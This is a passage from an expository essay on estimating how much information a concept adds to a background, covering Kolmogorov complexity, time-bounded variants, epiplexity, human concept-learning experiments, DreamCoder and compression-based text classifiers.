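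The distance cannot be approximated from above. When a string x is compared with itself, the numerator is a constant, so the distance is roughly 1/K(x). Approximating 1/K(x) from above would let us approximate K(x) from below, which is impossible.

Bauwens and Blinnikov give a short proof that no program can approach the distance from below. Suppose one could. Given n, it could search through pairs of n-bit strings until it confirmed that the distance between two of them is at least 1/2. Such pairs exist because, for any y, some n-bit x takes at least n bits to describe even when y is given. But the search needs only n, which is the length of either string, so a short program can compute each string from the other. For large n their true distance is therefore close to 0, which contradicts the confirmed bound.

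Allowing some error doesn't make the normalized information distance much easier to compute. Bauwens and Blinnikov proved that no approximation only from above or only from below can guarantee an error smaller than 1/2. On a suitable reference machine, every distance lies between 0 and 1, so always estimating 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009) had claimed in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* that no approximation from below comes within 1/2 of the distance. This was slightly too strong, and the 2010 version of the paper dropped it.

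Terwijn and colleagues speculate that compressors work as well as they do because natural data contain few regularities like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to a compressor. If so, a good compressor finds most of the regularity in the data. They say that nobody can prove this. Even if it holds for K, it doesn't make the subtraction reliable, because the two errors would still have to match to within a few bits out of a million.

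### The product of two primes

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so x can add almost nothing to y even when nobody knows a practical way to get x from y. For example, let x be a pair of random 1,024-bit primes, smaller first, and let y be their product. Random primes have almost no pattern, so no description of y is much shorter than the two primes followed by an instruction to multiply them. That description also contains x, so K(x + y) − K(y) is almost zero.

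The conditional complexity K(x|y) is almost zero too. A short program can divide y by 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a factor, which determines both primes. For primes of this size, that could take around 2^1023 divisions. Nobody knows of a short program that computes x from y quickly on an ordinary computer, and some widely used encryption depends on there being none.

A natural response is to count only fast programs. Let K^t(x|y) be the length of the shortest program that computes x from y in at most t steps, and define K^t for single strings and pairs in the same way. A program can compute x from y quickly if it includes one of the primes and finds the other by division. The table compares the lengths, leaving out constants and the couple of dozen bits that can be saved because the numbers are prime.

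| | No time limit | Simple fast programs |
|---|---|---|
| y alone | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| x and y together | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 |
| x given y | 0 | 1,024 |

The difference stays at zero even with the time limit, because multiplying is fast and the program for y can still contain the primes. Only the conditional complexity reflects the difficulty of factoring. So with a time limit, the two definitions of what x adds to y are no longer interchangeable.

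jacobt's measure therefore counts missing information and not the work of finding it. A time limit could change which of the two smile classifiers is simpler. Suppose that the 500-bit program for the intended smile concept would run for longer than the age of the universe, and that the shortest fast version needs 30,000 bits. A practical learner that prefers short programs would then choose the smiley-face recogniser, at 20,000. (These figures are invented too.)

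### When the chain rule fails

The chain rule appears to fail for the table under a time limit. *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kolmogorov suggested time-bounded versions of the rule as a research question as early as the 1960s. The classical proof doesn't work for these versions because it relies on an exhaustive search through programs.

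In the 1990s, Luc Longpré, working with Sarah Mocas and then with Osamu Watanabe, showed that if the time-bounded chain rule holds, one-way functions do not exist. Much of cryptography relies on these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists.

The argument is simplest when the function f never gives two inputs the same output. Let x be a random n-bit string and let y = f(x). Describing x and y together takes about n bits, since y can be computed quickly from x, and describing y alone also takes about n bits, since there are 2^n equally likely outputs. If the chain rule held with a logarithmic error, a fast program of perhaps 3 log n bits would compute x from y. There are only about n^3 programs of that length, so one could invert f by trying them all and applying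 f to check each answer.

Hirahara and colleagues also proved the converse, so one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient procedure generates pairs of strings for which the time-bounded rule fails a non-negligible fraction of the time. Their result uses a version of K^t in which the program also has access to a shared random string.

For the converse, suppose that there are no one-way functions, so an efficient algorithm can invert any easily computed function on most of its outputs. To describe x when y is known, we can give a fingerprint of x, a short string computed by a randomly chosen rule. If y leaves a thousand equally likely candidates for x, a fingerprint somewhat longer than ten bits will usually single out the right one. Generating a pair x and y and computing the fingerprint is easy, so by assumption an efficient algorithm can recover x from y and the fingerprint. This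 gives a description of x that is about as short as the chain rule requires and from which x can be recovered quickly.

A variant of K^t allows randomised programs that print x with probability at least two thirds. Hirahara and colleagues proved the equivalence for this variant only with looser time limits, and *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) removed the need for them.

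Longpré and Watanabe showed that the chain rule for ordinary time-bounded complexity holds if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Proving that the rule fails would therefore prove that P and NP differ and settle one of the main open problems in mathematics. Researchers have made more progress on measures that count running time instead of limiting it. Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026), in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations*, proved without relying on unproven assumptions that the chain rule fails for the randomised version of Levin's measure.

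A time limit makes complexity computable in principle. One can run every program up to the length of x for t steps and take the shortest that prints x, though for a string of 1,000 bits this means running around 2^1000 programs. Liu and Pass (2020) showed in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm for this time-limited complexity, K^t, is wrong on at least a small fraction of strings. So if cryptography is secure, no efficient method computes K^t correctly for almost every string.

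These theorems mean that anyone who measures relative complexity with limited computation must choose between subtracting the background's complexity and conditioning on the background, because the chain rule no longer guarantees that the two answers agree. They do not show how often real classifiers and datasets resemble a pair of primes and their product.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure in 2026 that includes the limit on computation from the start. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and it measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Let X be a random dataset, and consider every program P that assigns probabilities to datasets and runs within a time limit T. Choose the program that minimises

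length of P + expected value of log 1/P(X).

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using P. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, and the second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that still looks random.

A million coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator gets nearly the same scores, because it looks like random bits to a learner that cannot find the seed in the time available. But if the generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator.

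Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the effect of computation with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. There are only 256 rules of the kind they used, so 8 bits specify any of them. They trained language models to take the starting state of a row of 64 cells and predict its state after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned to predict the result, so there was little structure to acquire. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they improved slowly and acquired a lot of structure. By jacobt's measure the final states add almost nothing to the starting states under any of the three rules, since one can compute them by applying the rule 48 times.

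The order of the data can also affect how hard it is to predict and how much structure a model learns from it. If one-way permutations exist (one-to-one functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), the total time-bounded entropy is higher when a learner predicts the output before the input than when it predicts the input first. In an experiment on chess games, some models trained on games with the moves first and others on games with the final position first. The data was harder to predict for the models that had to work back from the final position to the moves, but they learned more structure from it. After further training, they did about as well as the other models at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

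Estimating epiplexity can run into the subtraction trap again. The simpler of Finzi and colleagues' two methods subtracts the code length of the training data given the trained model from the code length of the data and model together. They point out that both quantities are only upper bounds, so the difference is not a bound on the information in the model, and that the chain rule behind the subtraction does not extend to programs with a time limit. Their second method avoids both problems by constructing an explicit code for the model, but it is usually two to ten times slower. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives a low-compute signal at each training step, which a learner would need to minimise epiplexity directly, as jacobt's procedure requires.

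The conditional version of epiplexity is the closest to what jacobt wanted. It is the length of the best time-limited program for predicting one thing from another, such as labels from pictures, and Finzi and colleagues define it directly rather than by subtraction. The background can also be a fixed string, such as a trained model, though they leave that use for later work. But they developed epiplexity to choose training data, where a high value is attractive because the learner may be able to reuse the structure elsewhere, while jacobt would treat a long classifier as a reason for distrust. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner has acquired, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not measure whether that structure is relevant to a particular new task.

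## Choosing what counts as already understood

The same classifier can add a million bits to one background and a few hundred to another, so someone has to choose the background before measuring anything. Enlarging the background can only make a classifier cheaper, apart from a constant. A program that turns y into x still works when it also receives z, because it can ignore z:

K(x|y, z) ≤ K(x|y) + O(1).

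This holds for the rival classifier as well as the intended one. In the invented example about smiles, the intended concept adds 500 bits and the smiley-face recogniser adds 20,000. If the background contains the recogniser's source code, the rival adds only the 50 or so bits needed to point to that code, which makes it simpler than the intended concept. If the background contains a library of a million classifiers, each adds only the 20 or so bits needed to pick one out of a million, so they all have about the same relative complexity.

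One should also choose the background before looking at the candidate classifiers. Otherwise one could include a favourite classifier in the background and then report that it adds almost no complexity.

### Four kinds of background

| Background | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The data rely on the concept, and running time does not matter | A concept can be cheap although nobody can extract it |
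| Earlier classifiers | Someone chose useful categories and labelled them correctly | Errors carry over to every classifier that reuses them |
| Library of routines | The new task resembles the tasks that shaped the library | A concept looks arbitrary because no earlier task needed it |
| Trained model | The model learned the concept from its training data | It may make the rival cheap too, and nobody has a list of its contents |

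jacobt's procedure uses the first two together. The raw data keep the choice of background fairly free of anyone's opinions about categories, but they leave all the work of finding the concepts to the learner. Earlier classifiers do some of that work. Suppose, though, that the classifier for "person" accepts mannequins. Then "expression of a happy person" accepts smiling mannequins, and its short length gives no warning.

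A library stores routines that a program can call directly, so it shortens the description of a concept only if someone or something has already found the routines that concept needs. A trained model stores them in a less organized form, but it is often the practical choice because its probabilities convert directly into code lengths.

### Short formulas and easy concepts

Psychologists have tested whether people find concepts with short descriptions easier to learn. In 2000 Jacob Feldman of Rutgers University published experiments on Boolean concepts, which combine yes-or-no features using "and", "or" and "not". People saw drawings of amoebas that differed in features such as the shape and size of their nuclei, and had to learn which ones belonged to a particular species (described in Chater, 2000, *The logic of human learning*).

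Feldman measured a concept's complexity by counting how many times its shortest formula mentions a feature. "Large and round, or large and not round" shortens to "large", so its complexity is one. "Large and round, or neither" has a complexity of four, because a formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not" has to mention each feature twice.

He tested 41 concepts, covering every logically distinct type with three or four features and two, three or four members. Accuracy fell as the concept's shortest formula got longer. Within each of the six families he compared, formula length accounted for between 37% and 98% of the variation in accuracy. Two of those families contain only three concepts each, which makes a close fit easy to get.

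*Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) extended the idea to continuous features. Fourteen people played a video game in which they had to shoot enemy spaceships and land allied ones. The ships differed in the height of a tube and the radius of a pod, so each ship was a point in a square. Fass and Feldman divided the square into 16 cells and assigned four of them to one category, in 12 patterns. They described each pattern with a code for rectangles. A solid two-by-two block took 6.5 bits and the most complex pattern took 26.9. Description length accounted for 38% of the variation in performance across players and patterns.

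Neither study varied what people knew beforehand, but both measures assume that some things are already understood. Feldman's assumes the features and the three connectives. Adding "if and only if" as a fourth connective would shorten "large and round, or neither" to "large if and only if round", which has a complexity of two. Fass and Feldman acknowledge in a footnote that description length depends heavily on the choice of language.

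### Balloons and alphas

*The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition* (Pazzani, 1990) describes experiments that changed which background knowledge students could use while keeping the pictures the same. Each picture showed a small or large balloon, either yellow or purple, and an adult or a child who was stretching it or dipping it in water. The instructions differed by one line. Some students had to predict whether the picture was an "alpha", a meaningless label, and others had to predict whether the person would manage to inflate the balloon.

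After each guess, the student saw the right answer. Each student continued until they had made six correct guesses in a row or had seen 50 pictures. The first experiment had 88 students in four groups. The table gives the average trial number of their last error.

| Rule | "Is it an alpha?" | "Will it inflate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Small and yellow | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| Adult or stretching | 30.8 | 9.4 |

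Both rules use two features, so they have the same complexity under Feldman's measure. People usually learn "and" rules faster than "or" rules, and the alpha groups did. The groups asked about inflating learned the "or" rule faster, because the students knew that adults are stronger than children and that stretching a balloon makes it easier to inflate. The same knowledge may have made "small and yellow" harder to learn, but the gap between 18.0 and 29.1 was slightly too small to be statistically significant in Pazzani's test.

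In a second experiment, with 54 students, the rule was "adult and stretching". Students who were thinking about inflation made their last error on trial 8.9 on average, compared with trial 13.8 for the alpha group. So the knowledge helped with both the "and" rule and the "or" rule. It suggested which features to look at, and students had to learn from the pictures how the features combined.

There are six ways to choose two of the four features, four ways to choose their values and two connectives, "and" and "or". That makes 48 rules, so specifying one takes 5.6 bits. Someone who already suspects that the rule uses "adult" and "stretching" needs one bit to say that the suspicion is right and another to choose the connective. Those two rules therefore take 2 bits each. Every other rule takes 6.6 bits, because it takes an extra bit to say that the suspicion is wrong.

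Another of Pazzani's experiments resembles the problem of rival classifiers. During training, people always stretched the yellow balloons and dipped the purple ones, so colour and action predicted the answer equally well. A test with the pairings swapped showed which rule each student had learned. Of the 28 students who predicted inflation, 26 used the action alone and none used colour alone. In the alpha group, 13 used the action, 8 used colour and 7 used some combination. Both groups saw the same examples, so background knowledge must have influenced which rule they learned.

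Pazzani also wrote a program that learned the "or" rule with different sets of prior beliefs. On average, it made its last error on trial 3.9 with correct beliefs, 15.1 with one true and one false belief, 18.4 with no beliefs, and 20.1 with two false beliefs. The difference between the last two was not reliable. In this small task a partly false background was still useful, but the program could drop a belief when the examples contradicted it. A learner that never sees such examples has no reason to drop its false beliefs.

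### Learning a part first

The students in Pazzani's experiments arrived with their background. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, created one during the experiment. Their participants watched a disc with stripes and spots hit a stick made of segments, which then changed length. The rule was

new length = stripes × old length − spots.

There were six examples, three with only stripes and three with both stripes and spots. One group saw the stripes-only examples first and another saw them last. After three examples, and again after all six, participants wrote their best guess at the rule and predicted the result for eight new pairs. The examples stayed on the screen throughout. Two experiments, with 165 people each, included these two groups and a third. The second experiment swapped the roles of stripes and spots.

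After all six examples, 44.7% of the predictions in the group that began with stripes matched the rule, compared with 22.6% in the group that began with the mixed examples. Guessing would give 5.9%. In the first group, 37.8% of people could state the rule, compared with 6% in the second. Of those who had worked out the multiplication from the first three examples, 79% later found the whole rule. Most people who began with the mixed examples wrote down a complicated idea, and half of them later kept it or added to it.

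The gap is smaller in the first experiment alone, where 46.9% of predictions matched the rule in one group and 33.0% in the other. *Powering up causal generalization* (Zhao, Bramley and Lucas, 2022) had already reported these results.

Both groups ended with the same six examples, so if the background is the raw data, the rule has almost the same conditional complexity for everyone and the measure predicts no difference between the groups. It does predict a difference when the background includes what people had already worked out. A computer model that stored and reused its earlier findings reproduced the effect of order, while a model that always built rules from the same basic operations did not.

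Two further experiments, with 120 people each, showed that newly learned parts are only some of the background. Here the examples fitted both the original rule and a second one,

new length = stripes × (old length − spots).

Of the people who saw the stripes first, 25.4% gave the original rule. Those who saw the spots first should have stored "old length − spots" and then reached the second rule, but only five of them gave it, and 8.7% gave the original rule. People seem to already prefer adding or subtracting last, and a few examples did not overcome that preference.

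### Endress's objection

*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that formal complexity is generally a poor guide to what people find easy. One example is a pattern in which something repeats, as in the invented word "dubaba". Adults learn such patterns when the vowels repeat but can fail to notice them when the consonants do. Rats learn both equally well. Adults also fail to learn the pattern with nouns and verbs, as in noun-verb-verb, but learn it with animals and clothes. The formal operation is the same in every case, so its description length cannot explain the difference.

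He adds that the choice of language can change how two tasks compare in complexity. A program that multiplies can be as short as one that adds if the language has both operations, but it is longer if the language has only addition, because the program has to define multiplication first.

A richer background can answer part of this. Suppose y contains the machinery of human speech perception, including a routine for comparing the vowels of successive syllables. Then a description of the vowel pattern only has to call that routine, while a description of the consonant pattern has to include its own. A rat's background would contain no such preference for vowels. Endress himself thinks any workable measure must start from the operations available to real learners.

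The reply becomes circular if a researcher adds a routine to the background whenever people find something easy, because the explanation would then fit any result and so couldn't predict what people will find easy. Pazzani avoided this by stating in advance what the students knew about balloons and which rules that knowledge would make easier to learn.

Choosing a background also doesn't answer the whole objection. Endress suggests that people often prefer simple explanations because they are easier to hold in working memory, but K doesn't account for memory limits or running time. He also doubts that people try to save storage, given that a college-aged adult knows about 50,000 words.

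This is only a limited problem for jacobt's proposal, which requires that the concepts people use take few bits to describe given the machine's background, not that people minimise description length. People constantly use these concepts to explain things, which is why jacobt expected them to take few extra bits. But if some concepts feel simple because people evolved special machinery for them, a machine that compresses human records may still need many bits to describe them.

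### DreamCoder

Kevin Ellis and colleagues built DreamCoder, a working system related to the 2012 procedure. It writes a program to solve each task in a collection, using a library of routines that grows as it works. It repeats three steps.

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, using the current library.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the solutions, and adds a fragment to the library if that makes the library and all the solutions shorter in total.
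3. It trains a neural network to guess which routines a new task will need, which speeds up the next search.

On tasks about lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned a routine that returns the nth largest number in a list. A program can use this routine to sort a list by retrieving the number at each rank in turn. The same program written in the original instructions is so long that the search would have had practically no chance of finding it.

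A routine belongs in the library if storing it there reduces the total number of bits. Suppose a routine takes 120 bits to write out and 10 bits to call. If eight solutions need it, writing it out each time takes 960 bits, while storing it once and calling it eight times takes 200. With two solutions, storing it still takes fewer bits, 140 instead of 240. With only one, storing it takes 130 bits instead of 120, so it is left out of the library.

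The second step applies jacobt's idea of compressing everything together. Because K can't be computed, DreamCoder has to use routines it can find with a search that finishes. It works on collections of small puzzles rather than the photographs and historical records jacobt had in mind.

People seem to benefit from shared structure in a similar way. In *Bootstrapping in Geometric Puzzle Solving*, He, Zhao and Bramley trained one group on puzzles whose best solutions shared a sequence of actions. That group outperformed a control group trained on puzzles of similar difficulty that had no shared sequence. In *Learning Sets of Related Concepts*, Hume and Pazzani found that people learned a set of causally related concepts faster and with fewer errors when the concepts were logically consistent with each other. The comparison group learned equivalent concepts that depended on the same features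 but were not consistent with each other.

### Would the background contain "person"?

DreamCoder's method of counting bits suggests that a compressing learner would acquire a model of persons once the model saves more bits than it takes. In the invented example about smiles, the model takes 1,000,000 bits. If it saves 50 bits on every photograph or document that involves people, the savings equal its size after 20,000 of them. The large collection that jacobt proposed would easily contain that many, whereas a system that only sorts lists would never reach that number.

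But the routines that save the most bits may have different boundaries from the human concept of a person. A model of the human shape also helps to compress pictures of statues and mannequins, and a model of conversation also helps to compress novels in which animals talk. A learner might therefore store "human-shaped thing" and "thing that talks and plans" as separate routines, and have none that matches "person" exactly.

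This need not be a problem, because a concept's relative complexity is low if there is a short way of getting it from what is there. Combining two stored routines and listing a few exceptions could take a few hundred bits. Many more bits are needed if the boundary depends on judgements that left little trace in the data, as in Yudkowsky's example of switching off life support.

A learner's background also determines how much its makers must say to point out a concept. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of "horse". A Chinese speaker, who already has the concept under another name, needs only one line in a dictionary. Someone from a culture without horses needs a description of a horse's anatomy and behaviour, and of how horses differ from other animals.

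### When two learners settle on the same categories

John Wentworth and David Lorell have worked out conditions under which two learners that look for short descriptions will form matching categories. Their example is a customer who points to an unfamiliar drink in a bar and asks for "one of those". The customer and the bartender have seen the same drinks but have never compared their categories.

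Suppose first that there is only one kind of drink. Each learner divides its description of the drinks into a summary, which it stores once, and a remainder for each drink. The summary has to meet two conditions.

- The summary and all the remainders together are about as short as any description of the whole set. The summary must then contain everything that two or more drinks have in common, or the remainders would repeat it.
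- For each drink, the summary and that drink's remainder are about as short as any description of that drink alone. The summary can then contain only what every drink has in common, since anything else would be wasted on some of them.

If both learners' summaries meet both conditions, a short program can compute either summary from the other. The customer's summary contains everything that any two drinks share, and the bartender's contains nothing beyond what they all share, so the customer's must include the bartender's. The same argument works in reverse. The program is longer when the summaries meet the conditions more loosely, and its length also includes a term that grows with the logarithm of the data's complexity.

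For example, suppose each drink is a string that starts with the same 1,000 random bits and continues with random bits of its own. The 1,000 shared bits are a summary that meets both conditions. But some sets of strings have no summary that does. If the first and second strings share one random stretch, and the second and third share a different one, the first condition requires the summary to contain both stretches, but the second condition rules out both.

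When there are several kinds of drink, the learners try to divide them into groups so that each group has a summary of this sort and different groups share no information. If such a division exists, it is unique, because any two drinks that share information must go into the same group.

That is a demanding requirement, since beer and lemonade are both liquids in glasses. They can form separate groups only if the background already includes what they share. The theorem handles this by assuming that both learners have the same background knowledge, so their agreement about drinks depends on already agreeing about much else. Wentworth and Lorell suspect that background knowledge is mostly organised in the same way, which would let learners agree on that too, but they have not proved it. They also assume that both learners have already divided the world into the same individual objects and use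 the same reference machine, though if the machines differ, the length of a program that translates between them can be added to the error term.

A person and a machine meet these assumptions only loosely. The theorem shows that agreement between different minds need not be a coincidence, but not how often real data contain such summaries. It also gives no special protection against the smiley faces. Photographs of smiling people and drawings of smiley faces both show two eyes above a curved mouth, and the conditions do not allow them to go into separate groups unless the background already contains that pattern.

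## Estimating the bits in practice

Once someone has fixed the background y, the cheapest way to estimate what x adds to it is with an ordinary file compressor. Let C(s) be the size of a string s after compression. Compress y, compress y followed by x, and subtract:

estimate = C(yx) − C(y).

This is jacobt's formula with a compressor in place of the shortest program. When one upper bound is subtracted from another, their errors may not cancel, but here they largely do. A compressor that works strictly from left to right handles y the same way in both runs, so the longer output begins with the shorter one. The extra bits describe x to anyone who has y and the same compressor, so their number is an upper bound on K(x|y), up to a constant. Real compressors only come close to this. For example, gzip encodes its output in blocks, and adding x can change how it encodes the end of y.

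### Languages, authors and newsgroups

gzip shortens a file by replacing a repeated string with a pointer, which gives the distance back to the earlier copy and the number of characters to take from it. If y is an English book and x is an English letter, many strings in the letter have already occurred in the book and shrink to pointers. If the letter is in Italian, far fewer do.

In *Language Trees and Zipping* (2002), Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto used this to identify languages. They took 100 texts, ten in each of ten European languages, and treated each in turn as unknown. They appended a piece of the unknown text to each of the others, compressed the result, and looked for the text to which the piece added the fewest bits. In all 100 cases, that text was in the same language as the unknown one. The method worked quite well even on pieces of 20 characters.

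They then tried it on 90 texts by 11 Italian authors, including Dante and Pirandello. For 84 of them, the text with the smallest difference was by the same author, and for 89, at least one of the two texts with the smallest differences was.

The estimate depends on the lengths of the texts. As gzip moves through an Italian piece appended to an English text, it finds more of its matches within the piece and fewer in the English. If the piece is long, the result mostly measures how well Italian predicts Italian. Benedetto and colleagues typically appended 1 to 15 kilobytes to a text of 32 to 64 kilobytes.

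In *Extended Comment on Language Trees and Zipping*, Goodman objected that computer scientists already had better tools, and compared the compression method with naive Bayes, a standard technique that counts how often each word occurs in each topic and picks the topic under which a new document's words are most probable. The task was to identify which of 20 online newsgroups a message came from. On 192 test messages, naive Bayes made 26 errors and took five minutes, while compression made 91 errors and took 85 minutes.

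Naive Bayes can also be described as a compression method. A word with probability p takes −log₂ p bits in the best code for those probabilities, so the topic that makes a message most probable also gives it the shortest code. Goodman's test therefore compares two ways of using the same background, and word counts captured more of what distinguishes the newsgroups than repeated strings did.

### The gzip classifier and its score

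Twenty years later, *Less is More* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) revived the idea as an alternative to neural networks, classifying texts with gzip and about fifteen lines of Python. Its example uses three news items, two about a tiny flying robot from Japan and one about the swimmer Michael Phelps. Appending the second robot story to the first adds fewer bytes to the compressed file than appending the swimming story does.

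Raw differences favour short texts, which add few bytes to anything, so they used the normalized compression distance:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

This is the normalized information distance with compressed sizes in place of K. To classify a new text, the program computes its distance to every labelled text and assigns the most common label among the k nearest. Jiang and colleagues mostly used k = 2.

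On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, the gzip-based classifier labelled 93.7% of the test items correctly. BERT, a neural network that Google had pretrained on a large body of English text, reached 94.4%. The gzip-based classifier scored higher than BERT on news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, and on two other sets that differ from BERT's training text. A version of the paper appeared at a conference in 2023.

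The dispute was about how to score ties, which occur when the two neighbours have different labels. The published scores counted a tie as correct if either label was right, a rule the conference version mentions in an appendix. A classifier cannot break ties this way in actual use, because the right label is not available. Ken Schutte raised the problem in a blog post, and Sinai (2023), who rewrote the program independently, blames code that mixed making predictions with scoring them.

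Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the scores with ties broken at random, and again with only the nearest neighbour. He added two methods that ignore word order. One measures the share of longer words that two texts have in common, and the other trains a simple classifier on word counts. The table gives average accuracy on seven datasets.

| Method | Generous ties | Coin-toss ties | One neighbour |
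|---|---|---|---|
| gzip distance | 82.0% | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Shared words | 83.5% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| Trained word counts | 87.8% (no ties arise) | | |
| BERT | 88.1% (no ties arise) | | |

The correction removed gzip's lead over BERT on the full Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili datasets. With five labelled examples per category and one neighbour, gzip still beat BERT on Kinyarwanda and Swahili, but a classifier trained on word counts beat both by a wide margin. Opitz's shared-word distance was also much faster than gzip. On one large dataset with 100 examples per category, it took about five minutes to process the test items, while gzip took almost 16 hours.

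Gzip captures some information about a text's topic, and its accuracy is far above chance, but counting words does this better and with less computation. Researchers still build on compression distances. *Context Steering* (2025) clusters texts and audio recordings by these distances, then uses each object's effect on the clustering to construct features that separate the classes.

The normalized distance also suits jacobt's purpose poorly because it treats x and y alike. Suppose a classifier takes 1,200,500 bits to describe on its own but adds only 500 to a background of 10^12 incompressible bits. The plain difference is then 500 bits. With K in place of C, the normalized formula gives about 0.999999, nearly the largest possible distance, although the background supplies almost the whole classifier.

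### Checking the compressor

One can test a compressor before relying on it. Cilibrasi and Vitányi, in *Clustering by compression*, list conditions that it should meet to within a term of order log n, where n is the length of the longest string involved. Two of them are easy to check:

- C(yy) = C(y), so a second copy of y should cost almost nothing.
- C(xy) = C(yx), so the order should make almost no difference.

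The first condition often fails. *Clustering with Compression for the Historian* describes a script that measured each text's distance from itself. For a text of about 39,000 words, gzip gave a distance of 0.97458, when it should be close to 0. By the formula for NCD, the second copy took 97% as many bytes as the first.

gzip can point back only 32 kilobytes. A text of 39,000 English words is several times longer than that, so by the time gzip reaches the second copy, the matching passage in the first is out of range. Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente had warned of this in 2005 after measuring how several compressors depend on file size. *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* therefore assumes that two strings of the maximum length fit in the window together.

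Some compressors have larger windows. Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, tested four compressors on standard collections with files of up to 51 megabytes. All four failed the second-copy check. The compressed size added by the second copy grew quickly with file size for bz2 and for zlib, which uses the same method as gzip. It grew more slowly for lzma and PPMZ, though for lzma it jumped at around 8 megabytes. The order in which two files were joined mattered much less, and the compressed sizes for the two orders usually agreed to within the logarithmic term.

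Borbely then used NCD to assign malicious Android apps to four families, with one randomly chosen app from each family as a reference. Some apps were as large as 15 megabytes. The table shows how accuracy changed when she limited file size.

| Compressor | All files | References under 200 KB | All files under 200 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| bz2 | 29.8% | 75.4% | 89.7% |
| zlib | 33.3% | 29.2% | 37.9% |
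| lzma | 59.7% | 82.5% | 75.9% |
| PPMZ | 44.4% | 66.7% | 75.9% |

bz2 did little better than guessing on large files, but it was the best of the four compressors when every file was small. zlib never did well, probably because even 200 kilobytes is several times the length of its window. For large files, Borbely interleaved chunks of the two files being compared instead of joining the files end to end, which brings similar passages closer together. Her best variant raised bz2's accuracy from 29.8% to 52.2%.

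A compressor that produces smaller files does not necessarily estimate the differences between them better. On AG News, bz2 uses 2.57 bits per character and gzip uses 3.38, so bz2 gives the tighter bound on K. Yet bz2 was the least accurate of four compressors in Jiang and colleagues' tests with a few examples per category. They suspect that bz2 loses information about character order by rearranging the characters.

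They also tested the plain subtraction, joining 100 training texts from each category into one background. It did worse than NCD on long Chinese news stories in Roman letters (74.1% against 86.2%), probably because three of those stories are enough to fill gzip's 32-kilobyte window. It did better on the much shorter questions from Yahoo Answers (40.8% against 35.2%). Enlarging the background beyond the compressor's window doesn't help, so if jacobt's dataset filled 125 gigabytes, gzip would still use only the last 32 kilobytes.

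Even a compressor with an unlimited window would not solve jacobt's problem. Suppose y is a set of photographs and x is a list of which ones show a smile. No string of bytes in the photographs recurs in the list, so a program that looks for repeated strings cannot use the photographs to shorten the list, however much information about smiles they contain. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) limits compressors to objects that are given literally, such as texts, and for names and concepts it uses statistics from web searches. Today the obvious substitute is a trained model.

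### A trained model as a compressor

Any model that gives probabilities can serve as a compressor. Arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to encode a series of outcomes in a file at most about two bits longer than the sum of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to each outcome that occurred. A label with a predicted probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the sum, one with 1/16 adds four, and one with 0.99 adds about 0.0145.

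Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that such a compressor can work well on data unlike most of what it was trained on. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

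Those figures exclude the size of the model, which would take up far more space than the files. This would be a serious omission for a general-purpose compressor, but here the model is the background y, so the code length it assigns to x is an upper bound on K(x|y), up to a constant, without subtracting anything.

When x consists of labels, the inputs can count as given too. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post about a talk by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, describes a program that reproduces the labels from the inputs, using a classifier and a code that corrects the classifier's predictions wherever they differ from the true labels. The correction is shorter when the classifier assigns the true labels higher probability. The program's length also includes the classifier, and a neural network with millions of weights can take more bits to write out than the labels themselves.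 There are two ways to avoid writing out all those weights.

### Predicting each label from the earlier ones

Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential" coding, leaves the weights out of the message altogether. It works as follows.

1. The learner receives the next input and gives a probability to each possible label.
2. The true label is added to the message, at a cost of −log₂ of the probability the learner gave it.
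3. The learner trains on this example, and the process repeats with the next one.

Someone who has the background, the inputs and the learning program can decode the message. They run the program to get the same probabilities for the first label, decode that label, train on it to get the probabilities for the second, and so on. The weights don't have to be sent because the recipient can reconstruct them. The total length of the encoded labels, plus the length of the learning program, is therefore an upper bound on the complexity of the labels given the inputs and the background.

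Take eight invented pictures, four with the label "smile" and four without. One learner has no background and cannot interpret pictures at all, so it can only count labels. After a yes labels and b no labels, it gives the next yes a probability of

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2).

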